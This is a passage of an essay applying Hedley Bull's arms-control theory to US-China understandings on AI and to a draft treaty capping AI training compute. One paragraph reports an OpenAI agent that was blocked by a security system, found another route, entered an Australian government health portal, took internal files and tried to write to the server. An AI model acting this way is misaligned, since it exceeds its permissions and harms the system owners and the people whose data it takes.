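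Because allies began with a common purpose, the laws of war are a better guide to how enemies behave. James Morrow (2007) graded how well each side in wars between states from 1900 to 1991 kept those laws on nine subjects, including prisoners, poison gas and the bombing of cities. Each side's conduct tended to follow its opponent's, and more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies complied better when they had ratified a treaty, but ratification made no such difference for other states.

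Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco (2006) studied the deliberate killing of civilians in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. Neither regime type nor membership of the Hague and Geneva conventions explained which states killed more. States killed more civilians when they were fighting long wars of attrition, facing guerrillas or trying to take territory. The two studies measured different things, so both may be right. A democracy may treat prisoners better and still bomb cities when it thinks this will end the war.

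Regime type may also be a proxy for other traits, such as respect for the rule of law. Beth Simmons (2000) studied governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade. Respect for the rule of law at home predicted whether they complied, but democracy as such did not. Simpson cites the lawyer José Alvarez's related observation that many governments with bad human rights records comply with their trade and economic agreements.

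All of these results may be skewed because governments choose which treaties to sign. A state may have an excellent record because it joined only treaties that required no change in its behavior. The evidence is too mixed to support a rule that democracies should make agreements only with each other. It gives some reason to expect democracies to be more careful after they ratify a treaty, and a stronger reason to examine whether each side can respond in kind if the other breaks the agreement.

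### Authoritarian international law

In *Authoritarian International Law?* (2020), the American legal scholar Tom Ginsburg asked what international law would look like if authoritarian governments had more influence over it. Liberal democracies had produced most of that law since 1945. He found that authoritarian governments prefer looser forms of cooperation, would rather negotiate disputes than take them to court, and favour rules that help regimes stay in power.

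The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional body founded by China, Russia and four Central Asian states in 2001, is one of his main examples. Its members signed a convention that year against terrorism, separatism and extremism, agreeing to share information and treat these as extraditable offences. Some of the violence they had in mind was real, but human rights groups complain that members use the convention's broad definitions against peaceful opponents, including people who have fled abroad.

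Such an arrangement goes well beyond coexistence. Non-intervention requires a government to stay out of its neighbour's treatment of dissidents, but the Shanghai convention may also require it to arrest dissidents who have fled to its territory and send them back, even if they have threatened nobody outside their own country. This duty fails the second question of the coexistence test, whether a rule governs conduct that endangers other states, and is closer to the solidarism of the Holy Alliance. A democracy can agree not to interfere with a one-party state's political system without agreeing to help protect that system from its critics.

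## Arms control between adversaries in Hedley Bull's theory

Hedley Bull wrote about nuclear weapons before he wrote his main works on the society of states. His book *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961) was read in London and in the new Kennedy administration. In it he assumed that governments would stay armed and keep distrusting one another, and he asked what they could still usefully agree about their weapons.

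Hedley Bull defined arms control as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy" (quoted in Krepon, *Hedley Bull*, 2012). The restraint can apply to how many weapons states have, what kind they are, where states put them or how they use them. Disarmament is only one form of arms control. Two enemies who agree to keep their bombers 200 miles from a shared border are also practising it, even if neither gives up any aircraft.

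### The dispute with Philip Noel-Baker

Bull learned about arms control from Philip Noel-Baker, whom he later came to oppose. Noel-Baker, a Quaker and former Labour minister, had campaigned for disarmament since the 1920s. In 1956 he took on Bull, then a new assistant lecturer, to go through the records of the disarmament conferences of the 1930s and see how near governments had come to agreeing. According to Robert O'Neill's chapter in Bell and Thatcher's volume, Bull found that the major states were far from agreement and moved further from it as tension grew in East Asia and central Europe.

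The largest of those conferences opened in Geneva in February 1932. Germany, disarmed after the First World War, demanded equality with France. France would not give up its superiority without firmer guarantees against a German attack. Experts spent months on which weapons counted as offensive, but no definition could settle whether Germany should be France's equal. Hitler took Germany out of the conference in October 1933.

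The two men parted in 1957. Noel-Baker published *The Arms Race* the next year and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1959. He wanted all states to disarm, with a United Nations strong enough to oversee it, and he thought arms races bred the fear that led to war. Bull replied in 1959 with a long and hostile review.

Bull thought political tension caused both wars and arms races. How threatening a weapon seems depends heavily on who owns it. Since the 1960s, France has had enough nuclear weapons to destroy British cities, yet hardly anyone in Britain worries about them, while similar weapons in Soviet hands caused decades of alarm. On this view, a disarmament treaty between enemies does not remove the tension that causes war, and they are unlikely to sign one while the quarrel lasts.

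Weapons can also make a quarrel worse, as Soviet missiles in Cuba did in 1962. Bull had allowed for this in the passages Krepon quotes, where he accepts that certain kinds or deployments of weapons may make a decision for war more likely, and that an arms race can take directions that undermine security. This concedes less to Noel-Baker than it may seem, because it is a reason to limit the dangerous weapons, not to abolish all weapons. But it does mean that Bull did not attribute war to political tension alone.

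Bull also made a pluralist argument, some years before he used the word, against the world authority that Noel-Baker's plan required. If states gave up their means of defence, the authority would need enough force to deal with any state that kept weapons back, and Bull feared that it would be oppressive. He preferred several centres of power because they left room for freedom and variety, even if the result was occasional wars.

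Noel-Baker had also argued that if war was an anachronism, so were armaments. Bull argued instead that nuclear weapons were what had made war between great powers an anachronism, and that making war less frightful would make it more probable. He therefore accepted nuclear weapons as a way for each side to deter attack by threatening a devastating reply, but not as a way to fight. He wanted NATO and the Soviet bloc to promise each other not to use them first. NATO governments disliked the idea because they relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies. Bull also opposed defences against nuclear missiles, since leaders who expected to survive a nuclear war might be more willing to risk one.

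Hoffmann observes that Bull was more pessimistic than the realists about how rationally states behave, and thought folly and miscalculation were always possible. This is in tension with relying on deterrence, which has to work every time because states might not survive one serious miscalculation. Bull had no full answer to this. He thought general disarmament was unobtainable, so the practical course was to make deterrence less likely to fail.

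That left agreements of limited scope, which Bull thought would last only if each party gained from them and could keep the weapons it believed it needed for its defence.

### Schelling's bargains

Thomas Schelling, an American economist whom Bull met in 1957, reached a similar position by another route. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he argued that enemies are rarely in pure conflict. Suppose a factory owner can afford to pay up to £30 an hour and the workers will accept anything over £20. They disagree about what the wage should be, but both would prefer any wage in that range to the factory closing. Nuclear rivals are in much the same situation, because each wants an advantage over the other but neither wants both countries destroyed.

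Robert Ayson, writing in Bell and Thatcher's volume, finds Schelling's influence in *The Control of the Arms Race*. Bull wrote there that an arms agreement represents "the striking of a bargain" and not the solution of a problem. In a footnote, he also credited Schelling with the argument that a stable balance may require large numbers of advanced weapons. Cutting weapons can therefore make war more likely. When each side has only ten missiles in known places, a surprise attack might destroy them all, so each has a reason to fire early. Neither side gains anything by going first if both have hundreds of missiles, many of them hidden in submarines.

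Bull and Schelling differed over where a common interest comes from. Schelling thought that enemies who can badly hurt each other acquire one just by having to deal with each other, even if they share no history or values. He borrowed evidence from Muzafer Sherif, a psychologist who in the 1930s asked people to judge the position of a point of light. Their answers were much closer together when they judged in a group than alone. Schelling thought states could likewise converge on a limit that stood out, such as the 38th parallel in Korea, without ever discussing it.

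Bull thought a common culture and history made such convergence easier. He also required more of order than a regular pattern. If two armies shell each other every morning at six, Schelling would call the pattern stable, but Bull would call it order only if it served some goal of social life.

Bull also doubted that enemies could settle much by signals alone. Reviewing Schelling's *Arms and Influence* in 1967, he accepted that tacit agreements exist and matter, but complained that Schelling offered little evidence beyond speculation. He did not recognise the American and Soviet governments in Schelling's picture of two purposeful individuals reaching understandings "with scarcely as much as a nod or a wink". Bull had earlier joked that the rational man of strategic theory turned out, once you got to know him, to be "a university professor of unusual intellectual subtlety".

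The Vietnam War supports Bull on this point. Schelling saw the limits on American bombing in the mid-1960s as part of a bargain with North Vietnam. Ayson thinks Schelling assumed a common interest that the leaders in Hanoi, who wanted the whole country, mostly did not feel. Even if an outsider can work out that two enemies would both gain from a limit, there is no basis for a bargain unless both governments see the gain.

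Schelling's account of where common interest comes from suits hostile governments better, though, because they may have no common culture. Bull seems to have moved some way towards that view. In a 1983 article looking back on the ideas of 1958 to 1961, he wrote that arms control needs "some perceived area of common interest" between the antagonists, without adding that they must share values. He also counted as arms control some measures that involve no formal agreement. For example, a government that puts electronic locks on its own warheads, so that no officer can fire one without authority, makes its rival safer too.

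### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting defences against long-range missiles. O'Neill lists it among the narrow, strictly defined agreements that Bull's early work anticipated.

A government may promise not to defend its own people against missiles because such defences can weaken deterrence, as some invented figures show. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and will refrain from attack so long as it expects at least 200 to land on it in reply. A surprise attack would destroy 70 per cent of the victim's missiles, leaving 300, which is enough to deter it. Now one side builds 150 interceptors, each able to stop one missile. Only 150 of the 300 surviving missiles would get through, so the other side would need about 1,170 missiles to be able to land 200 after a surprise attack. The interceptors would also be most useful to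 a country that struck first, since they would stop half of a weakened reply but only 15 per cent of a full attack. Each side's defence thus gives the other a reason to build more missiles and, in a crisis, to fear that waiting will let its rival strike first.

The two governments began with different views of missile defence. When American officials proposed limits on defences at a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. The Soviet Union was already building interceptors around Moscow. The United States then began its own programme, which survived in the Senate in 1969 only on the vice-president's casting vote. By 1972 many Americans thought a national defence would be expensive and easy to overwhelm, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear that American engineers would build a better one. These concerns allowed the two governments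 to sign a treaty limiting missile defences that year without agreeing on whether such defences were moral.

The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to build a missile defence of their whole territory, or a base for one. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota. Congress decided the American site was not worth its cost, and the army shut it down within months of its completion. The two governments also agreed not to develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, because a large radar deep inside it could help to guide interceptors.

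Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other instruments. They agreed not to interfere with these instruments or hide things from them, and they set up a joint commission to discuss suspicions. Neither had to admit inspectors, largely because the treaty covered big things that took years to build.

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of miles from the border and facing across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States called it a violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty but stayed in the treaty. In 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation, and the Soviet government took the radar down. The monitoring had worked, but the Soviet government took six years to admit what it had found. The treaty survived those years because both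 sides still preferred it to an unlimited contest.

The treaty bound only two states and did not limit offensive missiles or defences against aircraft and short-range missiles. A companion agreement froze the number of launchers for five years but not the number of warheads each missile could carry, and ten years later the two countries had roughly twice as many long-range warheads as before. A supporter of Noel-Baker could fairly say that the arms race had merely changed direction. Bull would reply that it had moved away from a direction that made striking first more tempting, although missiles with several warheads brought back some of that temptation.

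The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June. He argued that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that the danger now came from terrorists and from hostile states with a few missiles. North Korea had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

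The treaty had survived some of the worst years of the Cold War, and it ended when relations were fairly good. Bull had warned that arms control could not settle the future course of politics in advance, and in this case an improvement in relations undermined the treaty. The United States no longer thought it needed Russian restraint, and Russia was too weak to penalize it seriously for leaving.

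By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California against long-range missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had allowed more than that at a single site, but these were meant to defend the whole country, which the treaty forbade, and Russia could not be sure the number would stay small. In March 2018 Putin announced several weapons designed to get past missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal from the treaty for them. He might have built some of them anyway, but a state could be expected to react this way if a rival's defences might grow large enough to stop its missiles.

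### Great powers and their special rights

The 1972 treaty gave the same rights to two states of similar strength. Limits that cover many states usually have to deal with great inequality among them. To deal with it, Bull relied on great-power management, in which the strongest states take on special rights and duties for keeping order.

Astrov (2016), in *Great Power Management*, traces the term to a statement by Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, about procedure at the Congress of Vienna. Castlereagh advised the great powers to show early respect to the other states as a body. He explained that, without openly claiming authority over anyone, "you keep the power by concert and management in your own hands."

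Bull held that great powers have their status partly because of their armies and partly "by right", because other states recognise their special position. Astrov thinks Bull's account of how they keep order is confused. He argues that managing relations among the great powers is hard to tell apart from the balance of power, and that using superior strength over weaker states looks like the power politics Bull wanted to distinguish from international society. Only the weaker states' consent could make the difference, but Astrov, drawing on Ian Clark, notes that the arrangement rests on the consent of the great powers alone.

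The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is a useful test because the weaker states did have to sign. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.

| Subject | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | May keep them but not pass them on | May not make or acquire them |
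| Inspection | No duty to accept it | Must accept it for all their civil nuclear material |
| Civil nuclear energy | Should share technology if they can | May use it and seek help with it |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate towards it in good faith | Must do the same, with no nuclear weapons to give up |

The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Their privilege does not depend on regime type, since in 1968 two were communist and three were democracies. But the treaty's obligations are hardly reciprocal. States without the bomb were to renounce it and open their civil plants to inspectors, while the states that had it gave up little that they wanted to do. *Aims, Limitations and Achievements*, an article in *New Left Review*, quotes a delegate who wanted restrictions "though different in character, on all",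 and finds some logic in the French complaint that the treaty was not disarmament.

Most governments signed anyway, many for good reasons. The bargain between neighbours is reciprocal. A state that gives up the bomb gains a similar promise from the states around it, which may matter more to it than anything the great powers do. Some signatories, such as West Germany and Japan, already had American protection. Others wanted help with nuclear power or could not have afforded a weapon.

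India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China had tested a nuclear bomb two years later, so the treaty would have barred India from having a weapon that its rival could keep. Pakistan stayed out because India did. The treaty allowed France and China to keep their nuclear weapons, but they still objected to an arrangement designed by others and did not join until 1992.

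Bull had understood such objections before the treaty existed. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground and invited other states to do the same. Bull pointed out in *Bombs and Balances* (1963) that the United States had by then carried out 259 tests, the Soviet Union 126 and Britain 21, and that they stopped just as France and China were catching up. He compared the French and Chinese complaints to those of Germany and Italy against the peace settlement of 1919. The great powers could reply that "any order must be someone's order, and any order is better than none". Bull thought this reply might satisfy the great powers and convince others, but would not persuade the states they were trying to exclude.

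He saw two ways of dealing with those states. Under "nuclear self-denial", the great powers would get as little use as possible from their weapons, perhaps by promising never to use them first, so that other states would feel less need of their own. Under a "concert of nuclear powers", they would use the weapons to impose their will. Some Americans, for example, were suggesting a joint attack with the Soviet Union on China's nuclear plants. Bull expected such force to delay China's programme but strengthen its determination. He thought self-denial was better, but that it could only narrow the gap, because a state with overwhelming power cannot help being influenced by that power.

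### The criticisms of 1974

India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device in May 1974. Two months later, Bull spoke at a conference O'Neill had organised in Canberra. Bull called the Non-Proliferation Treaty an "already tottering structure". He thought nuclear weapons were becoming more important in world politics, to the states that had them and to those that wanted them.

Bull blamed the nuclear powers first, because they were asking others to do without weapons on which they themselves relied more and more. He saw little sign that this reliance would end. He also thought it useless to urge a government to forgo the bomb once it had decided it needed one for its security. He dismissed India's claim that its nuclear explosion served economic development, but he considered security a respectable reason, for India as much as for the states that already had the weapons.

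Bull also did not believe that a handful of states could keep nuclear weapons to themselves for ever. The technical obstacles were shrinking, and states wanted the bomb for prestige and independence as well as safety. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could slow its spread, which he thought worth doing because the more states had nuclear weapons, the harder it would be to prevent their use. He revised the address for publication in April 1975 as *Rethinking Non-Proliferation*, a month before the treaty's first review conference. He wrote that scepticism was growing about the whole attempt to control the spread of nuclear weapons. O'Neill and Schwartz (1987) reprinted the paper in their collection of his writings on arms control.

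Bull was right that the monopoly would not hold. Pakistan and North Korea have since built nuclear weapons, and nine states now have them. But that is still fewer than the 15 to 25 nuclear powers that President Kennedy feared in 1963 there might be in the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and almost every state is now a member. The unequal bargain has lasted much better than Bull's word "tottering" suggests. He probably gave too little weight to what non-nuclear states gain from one another's restraint.

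Bull remained critical of the great powers in his later work. In *The Anarchical Society* he argued that they could keep their special position only if they avoided conspicuously disorderly acts, met some demands for just change and made room for rising states. In the title of a 1980 article, he asked whether the United States and the Soviet Union had become "the great irresponsibles".

### What a limit between adversaries needs

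Bull's writings on arms control from 1959 to 1983 imply several conditions for a limit that enemies can accept and keep.

- Each government must see an advantage of its own in the limit. It is not enough that an analyst can show there is one. Kosygin rejected limits on missile defence in 1967, and five years later his government signed them.
- The political quarrel must leave room for bargaining, though the parties need not have settled it. The two superpowers were still fighting on opposite sides in Vietnam, one directly and one through its supplies, when they signed in 1972.
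- The parties should limit something definite and leave each other able to provide for their own defence. Bull thought arms control and military strategy had to form a single policy, so a limit that a country's generals are planning to get round is unlikely to last.
- The limit should reduce the temptation to strike first. Equal cuts do not always do this, and a large but well-protected force may be safer than a small exposed one.
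- If some states keep a privilege that others give up, the privileged states must make little use of it, and the others must get something they value in return. A rising power that gets nothing will probably refuse, and the existing powers may be unable to stop it.
- The parties have to go on wanting the limit. Bull saw no technical means of protecting an agreement from a later change of political will, so governments have to renew the bargain as their interests and relative strength change.

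Bull wrote much less about how each side would know that the other was complying. In 1972 each side could largely check this by satellite, because a missile defence needed large radars that neither government could easily hide.

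## What rival states have agreed about AI so far

The United States and China have reported three understandings on AI since 2024, covering the decision to use nuclear weapons, incidents involving AI, and military decisions in general. Neither government has published a treaty on any of them, so outsiders have to rely on the summaries each side issued after summits and, in one case, a television interview.

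### Human control of nuclear weapons

After President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping near San Francisco in November 2023, their governments agreed to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. CCTV News (央视新闻) recounts these events in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026).

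Both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons in nearly the same words, so there is little doubt that they agreed to it. It is less clear what they meant by "control". Suppose a computer system detects incoming missiles, recommends a response and leaves the president four minutes to approve it. The president still decides, but nobody has time to check the information behind the decision. A government could keep the promise this way and still lose most of the benefit of human control.

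The rule passes all five questions of the coexistence test. It guards against the worst violence states can do to each other, it binds both sides equally, and it does not depend on how either country governs itself. The two governments also have different reasons for wanting it. American presidents are unlikely to give up a power they hold as commander-in-chief. China's leaders have insisted since Mao that the Party commands the gun, and they would be unlikely to leave the final decision to software.

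The promise also required little of either state. The United States, Britain and France had already said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons, and nobody has shown that China planned otherwise. In Bull's sequence from habit to law, the rule is therefore an established practice that two presidents have now stated but not made law.

Neither side can check whether the other keeps a human in charge of launch decisions. American satellites could find a radar in Siberia, but they can't show what a program does inside a command bunker. This matters less than it would for most limits, because each government has its own reasons to keep a human in charge. Those reasons could weaken if a government came to fear that a surprise attack would kill its leaders. The Soviet Union had that fear in the 1980s and built a system to pass on launch orders after such an attack,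 though by most accounts officers still had to approve the launch.

### The Washington summit

The AI talks had to start again after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. He and Xi agreed at a summit in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called this dialogue the first on AI under the Trump administration. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it during trade negotiations in New York, according to CCTV News's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

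A Chinese spokesman said the negotiators in New York had followed the principles of "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence, and win-win cooperation", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Peaceful coexistence was also one of the Five Principles that China and India put in the preamble to their 1954 agreement on Tibet. In both cases the phrase describes how the parties mean to treat each other without obliging them to do anything specific.

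After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the White House and the Chinese State Council each published a text on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Subject | White House | State Council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
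| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts are close enough, apart from the name of the technology, to suggest that officials had settled most of the wording together. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The State Council called it AI the next day. Either Chinese officials had not agreed to the new term or they saw no need to use it.

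The difference in wording is probably harmless. On 29 September Trump ordered American officials to say "super intelligence" wherever they had said "artificial intelligence", so the two governments presumably mean the same technology. But many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. If an American official later read the text in that sense, the channel would cover far fewer incidents than China expects.

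### A channel without a duty to use it

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz said it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, this was not much clearer. Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It was also unclear whether the channel existed yet. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, an American think tank, told CCTV News by early October that he understood it was already running, but in November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

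Some commentators have compared the channel to the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline was a teleprinter link, and the agreement on it had an annex listing the circuits and machines. A closer precedent is the two governments' 1971 agreement, in which each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war. That agreement created a duty and described what would trigger it, whereas the 2026 texts create only a means of communication.

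One recent case shows how much a definition would have to settle. In June 2026, according to CCTV News, an AI agent made by the American company OpenAI was collecting Australian medical data when a security system blocked it. The agent found another way in, entered the data portal of a government health institute, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologised in September. It is hard to say whether the United States should have told China. No one had ordered the agent to break into a foreign government's computers, and a rival could easily mistake such an accident for an attack. But the government was Australia's, and Australia is not a party to the channel.

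A duty to warn would do well on the coexistence test. Each government has reason to fear mistaking the other's accident for an attack, whatever it thinks of the other's politics, and each would owe the other the same warning. Reciprocity might be harder in practice, because the country running more of the most capable systems would have more to report and might worry that an honest account of an accident would reveal how those systems work.

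So far, though, no such duty exists. Bull's sequence begins when states follow a rule because it works, and the two governments cannot do that until one of them sends a warning. Even then, the other may not always answer. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. At the Washington summit, the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This agreement suggests they knew the existing arrangements were weak.

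### The dialogue due in November

In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to use the next round to tell each other how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". This comes closer to frontier AI development than anything else the two governments have announced, because it concerns what a company does before it releases a model. But Bessent was talking about comparing methods, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development.

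It is unclear whether the session took place. On 17 November EconoTimes still described it as due. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit of 18 and 19 November, and both spoke about AI there. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) mentions no separate meeting of officials. According to the article, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the leaders' meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Officials may have met later in the month, or they may have treated the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised.

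Exchanging test methods would be a rule of cooperation if it became regular, because states can coexist without sharing their methods. Rivals could have a narrower reason to share them, since a dangerous flaw that one side's tests missed could harm people in the other's country. But neither government could learn from the exchange alone whether the other had applied the methods.

### Military decisions

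The Shenzhen meeting also produced the broadest and least publicly documented of the three understandings. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how this would work.

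Evidence of the understanding therefore comes mainly from one American official's account. That account is consistent with the Chinese Foreign Ministry's version of the meeting, in which Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control. But Xi's words in that version express a hope about AI in general, which falls short of an agreement about armed forces.

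Bessent also stated two different rules. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and then that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Many warships carry guns that can find and shoot down an incoming missile without an order, because a sailor would be too slow. If those guns used AI, the first rule would seem to forbid them from firing on their own, but the second would probably allow it, since shooting down one missile is hardly a major action. The second rule also lets each government decide for itself which actions count as major.

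"Involved" is also a weak word. CCTV News describes an American report from September about a naval patrol that came close to boarding a merchant ship because intelligence suggested it was carrying nuclear material. Just before the operation, an officer rechecked the intelligence report and found that an analyst had written it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. People were involved in that decision throughout. The boarding was prevented because one person had the time and authority to doubt the machine, and a useful rule would have to protect that time and authority.

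A rule between rivals requiring human involvement passes the coexistence test for the same reasons as the nuclear promise, but far more military practice conflicts with it. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy to make the American armed forces "AI-first" in every domain of warfare. Bull thought that a limit would not last if a country's military plans conflicted with it. The nuclear promise described what governments were already doing, but this rule would require them to change their plans. It is still only a stated intention, which comes before the first step in Bull's sequence.

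### The disagreement at Shenzhen

Trump told the APEC leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he granted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi had called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that in September a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman named the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, alongside dialogue with the United States.

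The two presidents disagreed about where states should make rules and how many they should make, and neither offered to limit his own country's most capable systems. This disagreement does not seem to make China the solidarist and the United States the pluralist. The UN Charter bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members, and a government can want common technical standards without wanting anyone to judge how it rules. Trump's objection was not a defence of political diversity either. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

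Both governments have also suspected that limits on AI development are a trick. In a September essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, argued that regulating frontier AI would require cooperation with China and warned against letting China become the dominant AI power. According to ChinaTechNews.com, Trump dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. The Chinese leadership and media close to it called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. If each side believes the other would gain from a limit, both will think it fails the third question of the coexistence test, even if its terms are equal.

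The September texts placed the AI talks within a "constructive" relationship "of strategic stability". CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that the two governments define that phrase differently. Rivals can often work together despite such a difference, but CFR also notes that the board they created to manage trade seems to leave out AI, advanced chips and export controls. A limit on AI development would depend on these subjects, because chips and the controls on selling them largely determine who can train the most capable models.

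### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants an agreement that includes more states. When Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for human control of AI in November 2026, his government also proposed a "Manchester Compact", which it will seek during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

Not all of these measures would be rules of coexistence. Disclosure of incidents could be one if it covered only dangers to other countries, as the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents does. Human oversight could be one too where the danger is a system that escapes its operators and does damage abroad. But requiring an official to review every benefit claim that a computer rejects would concern only how a government treats its own people. Many governments might adopt that requirement, but wanting to coexist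 gives them no reason to demand it of one another.

Beneficial use needs the most agreement, because governments would have to share some idea of what is good for people. A government that uses AI to find dissidents may sincerely call this public safety. Independent checks could require such a shared idea or not, depending on who does the checking and what they may look at. If Britain puts all four subjects in a single text, states that want the warnings may refuse to sign because of the rest, or every state may sign because the wording is too loose to bind them.

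The British plan also reverses the order Bull described as usual, because governments would announce the principle before building the practice. That can work, as it did with the 1986 convention, but those governments had just seen at Chernobyl how silence about an accident could harm them. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not law, so the compact would need the support of the president who, in Shenzhen eleven days before Burnham spoke, had opposed global regulation.

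### Incidents and weapons, but not development

Bessent perhaps best explained why these understandings were possible when he said that the military one had "nothing to do with competition". The same is true of the nuclear promise and the channel for incidents, since a country can keep all three and still train the largest model it can afford. Even the exchange of testing methods, the only item that concerns development, would leave each government free to release whatever models it liked.

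The record is fairly good evidence that two governments with opposed political systems can agree on some uses of AI and on the need to warn each other. They did so without discussing democracy or party rule, and under two very different American presidents, as a pluralist would expect. The record is much weaker evidence that they would accept a limit on how capable their AI systems can become. Such a limit would restrict the thing they are competing for, so each would need far more confidence that the other was complying, and none of their agreements so far includes a way to check.

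Both governments may still change their positions. Soviet leaders took five years to accept limits on missile defence. In September 2026 the two governments dismissed the idea of restricting AI development, but later that month they agreed to keep talking about its risks. This changed their tone more than their policy, and neither has yet proposed a limit on development that would bind both.

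## Writing a limit on frontier AI as a rule of coexistence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a binding limit on AI development as a draft treaty, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want states to prevent anyone from building it, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to do so safely, and they accept that no government is ready to sign.

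Under the draft, the United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council that sets policy by consensus. Either country could veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. Other states could join, but the Council could amend the agreement without those states' consent.

| Duty | What the draft requires |
| --- | --- |
| Ceiling on training compute | No new model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and no more than 10²³ for further training of existing models. Runs above 10²² need approval. |
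| Registration of chips | Every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be at a declared site. Each state files a register within 120 days and updates it every 90 days. |
| Restrictions on research | No prohibited work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across undeclared sites, or on better AI chips. |

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, and 10²⁴ is a million billion billion. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as many operations. The ceiling is lower than what companies had already reached. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 similarly set limits that forced navies to scrap ships. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

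### Reasons from realist premises

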